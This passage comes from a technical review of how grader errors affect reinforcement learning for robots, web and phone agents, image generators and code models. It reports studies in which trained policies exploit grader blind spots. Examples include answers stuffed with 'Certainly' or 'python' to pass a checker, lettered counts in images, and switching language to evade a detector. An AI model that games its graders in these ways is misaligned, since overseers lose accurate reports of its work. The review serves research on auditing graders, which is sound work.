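| Put a can in its place | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |

These are the same clips that guided the search, so the false-positive rate in training was probably above zero.

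Rewriting the prompt made the grader worse by the Youden index, which fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the square nut. Yet the policies trained with the rewritten prompts did better on both tasks. Here, removing false positives evidently helped training more than losing many correct passes hurt it.

Gumbsch and colleagues also compared graders on four tasks from the MetaWorld simulator, this time with one reward at the end of each episode. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% over the original prompt. Policies trained with RoboReward's ratings or the 2023 similarity score solved none of the tasks. Even policies trained with the simulator's true reward peaked at success rates of only about 60% to 80%.

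The search used ten demonstrations for a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the policy's success rate was 20% higher than with the original prompt and similar to the rate with a hand-written check of the arm's position. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with three training runs. The researchers also warn that a prompt may fit its few demonstrations too closely and fail if the scene looks different.

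### How often VLMs misjudge robots

FailBench tests 13 graders on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is a Youden index of 0.54 (twice the balanced accuracy minus one). On assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts are in contact, no grader exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60, or a Youden index of 0.20.

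Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a grader's errors are false positives or false negatives. One FailBench source consists of 30 failed kitchen attempts, so any pass a grader gives there is a false positive.

| Grader | Average balanced accuracy, other 13 sources | False-positive rate, 30 failed kitchen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 43% |
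| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 47% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 100% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0% |

These rates are rough because they come from only 30 attempts, and Gemini's rate was 43% in another run. RoboFAC-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to detect robot failures, rejects nearly every attempt, so it avoids false positives. On a balanced set from another source, it marked all 30 unsuccessful attempts as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successful ones, a false-negative rate of 93%. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on data in which about 80% of the attempts were failures.

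Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's reasoning and found that it often identified an ambiguity and then resolved it in favour of success. For one failed attempt to stack objects, the reasoning included the question of whether there was "any reason to believe it failed" and concluded that there was not. More reasoning may not fix this, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region needed to judge the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797.

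Newer models are also uneven. Chen tested several on a low-cost arm called the SO-101 and on a mixture of other robots and laboratories.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, other robots and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B, ten frames | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it was fine-tuned from, ten frames | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |

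Fine-tuning helped on the SO-101 but not elsewhere. Similarly, in FailBench, all five graders that specialise in robot failures scored below the general models they came from. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the drop in Chen's second column, though, because the general models' scores fell too. Some of those clips are probably harder to judge. Chen hasn't yet used RoboJev's verdicts to train a robot.

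### Training a judge on web agents' attempts

Benchmarks for software agents often include a hand-written check for each task, but training needs many more tasks than have such checks. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generated new tasks from the ones its agent had failed and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to grade attempts at them. The grading model was trained on attempts by the *WebRL* agent and by agents trained with other methods, labelled by the existing checks. It reads the instruction, the list of past actions and the HTML code of the final page, rather than screenshots. The reward is 1 if the model gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO".

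On 100 attempts that people had labelled, this model was right 79.4% of the time. GPT-4 was right 71.2% of the time with the same input, and GPT-4V, which could read screenshots, was right 70.5% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Reinforcement learning improved Llama-3.1-8B even though the trained judge was wrong about one time in five. The model's success rate on 165 test tasks rose from 4.8% to 20.6% after it imitated human demonstrations, and to 42.4% after reinforcement learning. The benchmark's own checks, not the trained judge, produced these scores. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) retested the published model and reported a success rate of 38.8%.

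Hand-written checks also make mistakes. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (2024), about half of a weak agent's recorded successes on two websites were false because the agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on impossible tasks. Even a low false-positive rate can make many of the passes false if real successes are rare. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the grader correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, about two-thirds of the passes are false.

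### Checking the live environment

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) supplements the agent's recording with a check on the same device. After the agent finishes, a language model plans the check and a second agent carries it out. If the task was to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for them. It then summarises the original attempt and its own findings as short claims, and the language model decides whether the two sets of claims agree.

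Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps.

ProRe's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only recordings. Accuracy understates the difference for weak agents. One agent succeeded only 7.9% of the time, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been about 92% accurate. On that agent, the best recording-based judges had F1 scores of at most 25, compared with 66.7 for ProRe.

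Dai and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Their counts give these error rates:

| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| With a check based on a generic question | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| With a check planned for the task | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| With claims compared as well | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| With repeated checks as well | 5.5% | 4.9% |

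At first, checking mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. That makes sense, because a correct attempt may look like a failure if the second agent can't find the right page. Comparing claims brought the false negatives back down but added some false positives. The sample was apparently only about 116 attempts, so some of these changes amount to two or three verdicts.

ProRe costs about $0.06 per attempt, or roughly $15 for 256 attempts. Dai and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should try again, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. They left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. The phone or computer must also stay available, in the state the agent left it, until ProRe finishes its check.

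### Having the agent collect the evidence

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent responsible for proving that it succeeded. The agent can take extra steps just to produce evidence, such as looking for a new browser extension's icon in the toolbar after installing it. It then submits a few *exhibits*, each consisting of one action and the device's response. The agent chooses exhibits by number from its history and can't edit them. This matters because an agent's own summary could leave out its failures, a problem similar to the self-praise in the written answers.

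The judge reads the exhibits instead of the whole history. It is told to assume that anything not shown didn't happen, which is the opposite of Gemma's tendency in FailBench. In the experiments, the exhibits were text descriptions of the phone's screen rather than images, and the judge was the language model DeepSeek-R1. It graded each submission three times, and a submission needed at least two passing grades to succeed.

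An attempt earns 0.2 for submitting relevant evidence, even if the evidence shows that the task failed, and another 0.8 for success. GRPO can give the smaller reward more influence than its size suggests. If all eight attempts in a group fail but only one submits relevant evidence, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a successful attempt would get if the other seven earned nothing.

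| Agent | Before training | After imitating examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The table shows success rates on 138 phone tasks. A different language model graded each attempt from its full history, so an agent couldn't score well just by selecting flattering exhibits. Imitation produced most of the improvement for every agent, and reinforcement learning added between 0.3 and 9.4 percentage points. Cai and colleagues didn't train the same agents with a judge that read the full history, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the exhibits.

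Genuine evidence can still mislead a judge. An agent could turn on a phone's dark theme, turn it off again by mistake, and submit evidence of only the first step. A judge that sees only this evidence could not detect the mistake, but checking the live phone would show that the theme is off.

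## Measuring how often a grader is wrong

Published error rates are at best a rough guide to how a grader will perform in a new training run, because they were measured on other policies and instructions. A developer can measure the rates directly by sampling a few hundred outputs from the current policy, having several people label each one without seeing the grader's verdict, and calculating how often the grader passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones.

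### Collecting the labels

Annotators should label each requirement separately, because a grader that is reliable on colours can still be poor at verbs. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues gave annotators a checklist with an entry for every atom in the prompt. They also asked whether the objects were well formed, so that annotators wouldn't confuse image quality with prompt-following. For example, a picture of two dogs, one with two faces, follows the prompt "two dogs" but fails on quality.

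Written rules help with borderline cases. In the same study, one object counted as above another if it was higher in either the three-dimensional scene or the two-dimensional image. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) checked whether image generators drew the requested number of animals, without counting any animal that had most of its body outside the frame.

Even with such rules, people disagree. Two researchers independently labelled 300 of the animal pictures, agreed on 277 and settled the rest by discussion. When they labelled the sentiment of 300 short stories, they agreed on only 257. If people often disagree about a requirement, its wording may be at fault, and a grader's "errors" on it don't mean much.

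The false-positive rate is usually harder to measure than the false-negative rate, because a good policy produces few bad outputs. If 95% of outputs are good, a sample of 200 contains about ten bad ones. If the grader passes three of those ten, its actual false-positive rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Using harder prompts yields more bad outputs per label, but the measured rate then applies only to hard prompts.

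Labelling equal numbers of passes and failures can also mislead. Suppose a grader passes 900 of 1,000 outputs and fails 100. People label 100 of the passes and all the failures, and find six bad outputs among the passes and 70 among the failures. Each labelled pass represents nine passes, so the grader passed about 54 of roughly 124 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of 44%. Without this weighting, the rate would appear to be 6 out of 76, or 8%.

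Auditing only the images a grader failed gives neither its false-positive rate nor its false-negative rate. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for checking and repairing generated images, audited 227 images that GenEval's grader had failed. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct, including 71% of those for colours, 89% for positions and all 16 for two-object prompts. But the false-negative rate is the share of correct images that the grader failed. The grader passed about 90% of all the images, so if all of those were correct, its false-negative rate was roughly 9%. GPT-5.5's own errors could also have shifted these numbers.

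### Why overall agreement misleads

The simplest summary of an audit is the percentage of outputs on which the grader and people agree. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time, but it is useless for training because it gives every output in a group the same reward. The table compares this grader with one that makes more mistakes overall but can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

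| Grader | Agreement with people | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Passes most good outputs and few bad ones | 89.5% | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |

Real judges can come close to the first row. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge other models' feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with people 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that passed everything.

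Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. It is better by Youden index than the judge with 91% agreement, at 0.37 compared with 0.21, even though it would agree with people only about 82% of the time on data with the same share of invalid feedback.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the Youden index or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy. Neither depends on the share of good outputs in the sample, whereas agreement, F1 and Cohen's kappa all do. The index also has a direct meaning when a developer compares two models or two versions of a policy:

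measured difference in pass rate = J × true difference

If a policy improves from 60% to 80% good outputs, a grader with an index of 0.5 shows a gain of 10 points instead of 20, assuming its error rates are the same for both versions of the policy.

The index counts false positives and false negatives equally, which isn't always right for a reward. In Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments, robot policies learned better from graders with a lower index but fewer false positives. An audit should therefore report the two rates separately.

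### How GenEval's grader drifted from human judgment

A grader can also get worse without changing. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of images that eight generators had made from GenEval's prompts. They also tested longer, rewritten prompts on six of the generators. Three people judged each image, and the majority decided the result. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

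The table gives the results for the original prompts, with the generators roughly in order of age. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
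| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. This error also changes the ranking, because GenEval scores Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, while people score it slightly above. Papers on new generators often report GenEval gains of two or three points, much smaller than the error for Gemini.

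This happened because the detector stayed the same while the pictures changed. It was trained on COCO photographs, so it recognised the dining table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew but labelled Bagel's less typical one as a bench. For the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew both objects correctly, but the detector labelled the toothbrush as a bird. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, and birds are often in the sky.

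A grader's overall score can be close to the human score even when the grader makes many mistakes, because false positives raise its score and false negatives lower it. When GenEval came out, its grader agreed with people on only 83% of images, even though its overall score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was close to the human one. In Saaro and colleagues' data, the VLM LLaVA wrongly passed nine of 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and wrongly failed 13. Its pass rate was only four points below the human one, although 22 of its verdicts were wrong.

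For the same reason, a gap between scores gives only a minimum error rate. Of Gemini's pictures, 93.1% were good. If GenEval's grader passed none of the bad ones, it must have failed 17.7 of those 93.1 percentage points, or 19% of the good pictures. That share would be higher if the grader passed any bad ones.

### Vision-language models drift too

Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, with three versions of the Qwen VLM. Each version distinguished correct images from incorrect ones well when the generator was older than the VLM, but less well when the generator was newer. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which asks a question about each atom of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC over all eight generators.

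| VLM | Released | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 88.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 92.4 | 94.5 |

Soft-TIFA with the oldest VLM still did slightly better than VQAScore with the newest. Kamath and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar-looking pictures have less effect on answers about single atoms than on answers about the whole prompt. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer period.

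In training, the policy is itself a new generator, and each update can move its pictures further from those the grader learned from. Saaro and colleagues found that the same detector's error rates varied between generators. DETR, trained on COCO, passed six of 39 wrong pictures (15%) from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two of 35 (6%) from Flux.1-dev, but chance could explain the difference in such small samples. LLaVA passed none of the 10,000 pictures from a third generator, Stable Cascade, although people found five correct ones in a sample of 100.

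A developer should therefore audit the starting model, then repeat the audit during training, especially when the reward rises quickly, and again on the final policy.

### What the drift suggests about Flow-GRPO

If the grader gives 75% to a generator that people rate at 93%, Flow-GRPO's policy may have reached 95% partly by learning to draw objects in a way the detector recognises. This is an inference from the two sets of scores, and neither study reports it.

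The arithmetic partly supports it. If the grader failed a trained policy's good pictures as often as it failed Gemini's, even a perfect policy would score at most 81%. But Gemini may be the wrong comparison, because the gap was smaller for the Stable Diffusion models. With the gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a perfect policy would score at most about 90%, which is still below 95%.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found a clear example of a policy adapting to the detector. For "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear, so the picture failed. Flow-GRPO's model with the KL penalty still drew toys, but the version without the penalty drew the animal and passed all 32 attempts. A person who asked for a purple bear could have accepted either picture.

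Most of the improvement in positions is harder to explain this way. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the position prompts. In a larger sample for those prompts, it placed the objects correctly in 5% of the pictures in which the detector found both, compared with 98% after Flow-GRPO. Since the detector found both objects in all of these pictures, the difference was in where the model put them. However, Zhang and Liu used the detector for every verdict, so human labels on the trained model's pictures would be a more direct test.

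### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer knows a grader's error rates, they can correct its pass rate. The grader passes some of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so if *p* is the true share of good outputs,

pass rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for *p* gives

p = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected pass rate is the observed pass rate minus the grader's false-positive rate, divided by the Youden index (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). If a grader has a false-positive rate of 30% and passes 30% of a policy's outputs, the corrected rate is zero, so all of those passes could be mistakes.

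Saaro and colleagues provide the numbers for a real example. They had Flux.1-dev draw 10,000 pictures of one to six animals, and DETR passed 6,330 of them. People labelled 100 of the pictures:

| | DETR passed | DETR failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of animals | 62 | 3 |
| Wrong number of animals | 2 | 33 |

The true-positive rate is 62/65, or 95.4%, and the false-positive rate is 2/35, or 5.7%. The corrected rate is therefore

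p = (0.633 − 0.057) / (0.954 − 0.057) = 0.642

The correction moves the estimate only from 63.3% to 64.2%, but it changes the uncertainty much more. With 10,000 pictures, the raw pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about one point, which ignores DETR's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in the error rates as well. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the margin is

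1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m(good) + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m(bad) ] / (TPR − FPR)

*r* is the pass rate, *n* is the number of outputs the grader scored, and m(good) and m(bad) are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labelled. In the example, the margin is about 4.9 points, or 5.7 with the adjustment. Nearly all of the margin comes from the 100 human labels, so having DETR grade another million pictures would barely reduce it.

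Using the 100 labels alone, the estimated share of good pictures is 65%, with a margin of about nine points, so adding DETR made the estimate more precise. A weaker grader can make the estimate less precise. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same method changes LLaVA's pass rate from 56.7% to 60.4%, close to the 61% from human labels. But LLaVA's Youden index is only 0.56, and dividing by it raises the margin to about 15 points, compared with about ten for the human labels alone.

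Saaro and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which treats the true share and both error rates as unknown and estimates them together. It also uses the human labels as direct evidence about the share of good outputs, so a weak grader harms the estimate less. The margins are about 4.6 points for DETR in the first example and eight for LLaVA in the second. The corrected estimates were closer to the human ones in eight of nine image comparisons, though this is partly because the method uses the same human labels.

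In the best case, DETR's verdicts on the 9,900 unlabelled Flux.1-dev pictures added as much information as about 270 more human labels would have. Adding LLaVA's verdicts on Stable Cascade pictures gave less information than using the human labels alone.

Using a language-model judge often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed either. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on each of two sets of exam questions. On the text questions, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers, and none did on the questions with images. Lee and colleagues got a similar result for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to save labels.

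A developer who only wants to know how good a policy is may therefore be better off having people label a random sample of its outputs. Training still needs a grader, and correcting the grader's average doesn't fix its individual errors. Applying the formula to every reward would make no difference under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction.

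A corrected score can also be badly wrong if it uses outdated error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose a grader starts with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 60% of the policy's outputs are good. During training, the policy starts producing a kind of bad output that the grader often passes, and the false-positive rate rises to 50%. The share of good outputs stays at 60%, but the pass rate rises from 59% to 77%. Correcting that with the old error rates gives 80%, so the policy wrongly appears to have improved by 20 points.

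## How grading errors change what the model learns

Correcting a pass rate for grading errors gives a better estimate of how good the policy is, but the policy still trains on the uncorrected verdicts. It can learn from a surprisingly poor grader if the errors are random, but even a low error rate can ruin a training run if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce.

### Why a poor grader can still teach

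Suppose that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is right, whatever else it contains. With *c* = 1 for a right output and *c* = 0 for a wrong one,

expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c = FPR + J × c

where TPR and FPR are again the true-positive and false-positive rates, and J is the Youden index. The FPR term is the same for every output, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The average reward for right outputs then exceeds the average for wrong ones by J, where an accurate grader would give a difference of 1.

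A grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has J = 0.6. If a policy gets 10% of its outputs right, then out of 100 outputs the grader passes nine of the ten right ones and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. Only a quarter of the 36 outputs it passes are right.

| Output | Average reward | Average reward minus the mean | The same, accurate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | +0.54 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

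Each of the 27 wrong outputs that pass gets +0.64, and each of the 63 that fail gets −0.36. The negative total is larger, so the average update is still in the right direction, but at 60% of its full size. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks it further, because the errors raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.30 to 0.48. Together, these effects reduce the average gap between right and wrong outputs in a large group from 3.33 to 1.25.

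Individual groups are much less reliable than the average across groups. This grader would reward only wrong outputs in about half of all groups of four. If its errors are random, the resulting updates favour no particular kind of wrong output and largely cancel over many groups.

### The switch at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If *p* is the share of wrong outputs, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

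dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong outputs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. The title refers to the prediction that errors change the rate of learning but not the policy's fate, as long as J stays positive.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The program checked each answer against unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

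| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fit the predicted switch at zero well. They are weaker evidence for the prediction that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped after two passes through the data, with those runs still behind. That prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the same equations predict that the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a lower J leaves it closer to the starting model. Errors then lower the final accuracy however long training continues.

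In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. At the start of training, the grader with only false positives passes 74% of programs, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. The grader with only false negatives passes 4%, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. In groups of eight, the two gaps are closer, at roughly 0.60 and 0.75, because the grader with only false negatives fails every program in most groups.

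Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a set of mathematics problems only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### When errors follow a pattern

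Real graders rarely make random errors. GenEval's detector merges overlapping apples into one, and language-model judges can give extra credit to answers that praise themselves. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the prompt or output other than whether the output is correct. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing such a property, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

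Suppose an image generator draws the requested number of animals in 40% of its pictures. Another 6% show the wrong number of animals but have the requested number written in the picture, like the lettering in Black and colleagues' experiment. The grader passes 90% of the correct pictures, 5% of the wrong ones without lettering, and 95% of the wrong ones with it. Its overall false-positive rate is 14% and J is 0.76, which would look excellent in an audit.

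The last two columns of the table show where training would end with two sizes of KL penalty, if the policy could only change how common each kind of picture is. Under the best policy, each kind's share is then its starting share times exp(average reward / β), rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

| Kind of picture | Share at start | Pass rate | Average reward minus the mean | Share with β = 0.2 | Share with β = 0.02 |
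|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | 40% | 90% | +0.46 | 82.5% | 35.4% |
| Wrong number, with lettering | 6% | 95% | +0.51 | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Wrong number, no lettering | 54% | 5% | −0.39 | 1.6% | 0% |

Even at the start, training reinforces the lettered pictures more strongly than the correct ones. With the larger penalty, the policy still ends up much better than it started, because nearly all the ordinary wrong pictures disappear. With the smaller penalty, it ends up worse than it started, although its pass rate rises from 44% to 93%. J falls from 0.76 to 0.03 and then to −0.05, even though the grader hasn't changed, because the remaining wrong pictures are the ones the grader passes.

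*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a simulation. When 30% of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both rose throughout the run, and when 50% were wrong, correctness fell from the beginning.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

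Egashira and colleagues introduced different kinds of errors into an accurate checker and used it to train two small language models to add and subtract decimals. Without the introduced errors, training raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 90%.

False negatives mostly delayed learning, even when they were extreme. For example, one checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then learned arithmetic.

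False positives could do lasting harm. In two experiments, the checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly continued with sound arithmetic, so the model kept some of its skill, but once every answer passed, the reward no longer favoured correct ones. Answers with "python" contained Python-like code followed by an invented output, so rewarding that word taught the model to stop doing the arithmetic.

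Egashira and colleagues used the accurate checker to measure how much better or worse than average the answers containing a given phrase were, in order to predict the outcome. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared in worse answers and to a plateau if they appeared in better ones. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers usually faded out before the model could exploit them.

The number of grading errors was a poor predictor of training results. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum in either direction, and another accepted them in only one direction. The second made fewer false positives at the start but gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because it consistently pushed the model's answers away from the true sum in the same direction.

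### Leaky tests that did little damage

These experiments used planted errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of small Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about a hundred tests per task, which catch many incorrect programs that pass the original tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks with the original tests as the reward, then repeated the training with the extra tests instead. The comparison used five random seeds, and Zhang published the plan for the main analyses and the threshold for a meaningful difference in advance.

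On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the model trained with the original tests. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the threshold. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without measurably reducing the model's ability. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

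Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and found that 47.6% had real bugs (95% interval 36% to 61%), while the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Close to half of the leaked reward therefore went to wrong programs, yet training didn't make them more common. In two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45.4% and 62.8%. Runs twice as long in those models showed no growth either, although the Llama-3.2-1B experiment was too small to rule it out.

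The original tests can still distinguish right programs from wrong ones overall, so J is positive, and Rad and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that the bugs won't become more common. It also predicts that they will disappear, but their share fell in only one of the three models. The models were already writing programs with the same faults before training. On the task with the most persistent leak, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were all different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single trick.

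An audit before training could show which tasks were prone to false passes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false passes during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false passes. The result applies to small models trained for a few hundred steps, and a larger model might find exploits that the small ones didn't.

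### Mistakes that many prompts share

Each bug in MBPP passes only on its own task, whereas the word "python" works on every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this difference with a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so the number of errors in the checker was the same in every run. In some runs every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others groups of problems, or all 64, shared one.

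At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. With GRPO, that share fell by about ten percentage points when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same one for all of them. This happens because one network answers every problem. If the checker accepts "37" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63, the rejections also make the network less likely to answer "37" on the first problem. Training on every problem makes "37" more likely if the checker accepts it everywhere. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer made no difference.

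The kind of error matters when deciding which errors to repair. Li and colleagues trained a network on a checker that had both a shared wrong answer and scattered errors, then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared wrong answer, compared with 90.9% after removing the scattered errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's own score was at least 97% in every case, so a developer watching the reward wouldn't have noticed a problem.

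The network had only about 100,000 parameters, the errors were planted, and in some settings the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the same mechanism explains why task-specific leaks like Zhang's don't spread.

### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar division in much larger models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders included answer keys, language-model judges and artificial graders with deliberately added errors.

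When a grader wrongly accepted particular answers, the policy learned to give them on the training questions, but the effect didn't carry over to new ones. One artificial grader accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, which is what chance would give. The benefit of correct grading didn't carry over much either. Training with the answer key or a far stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions.

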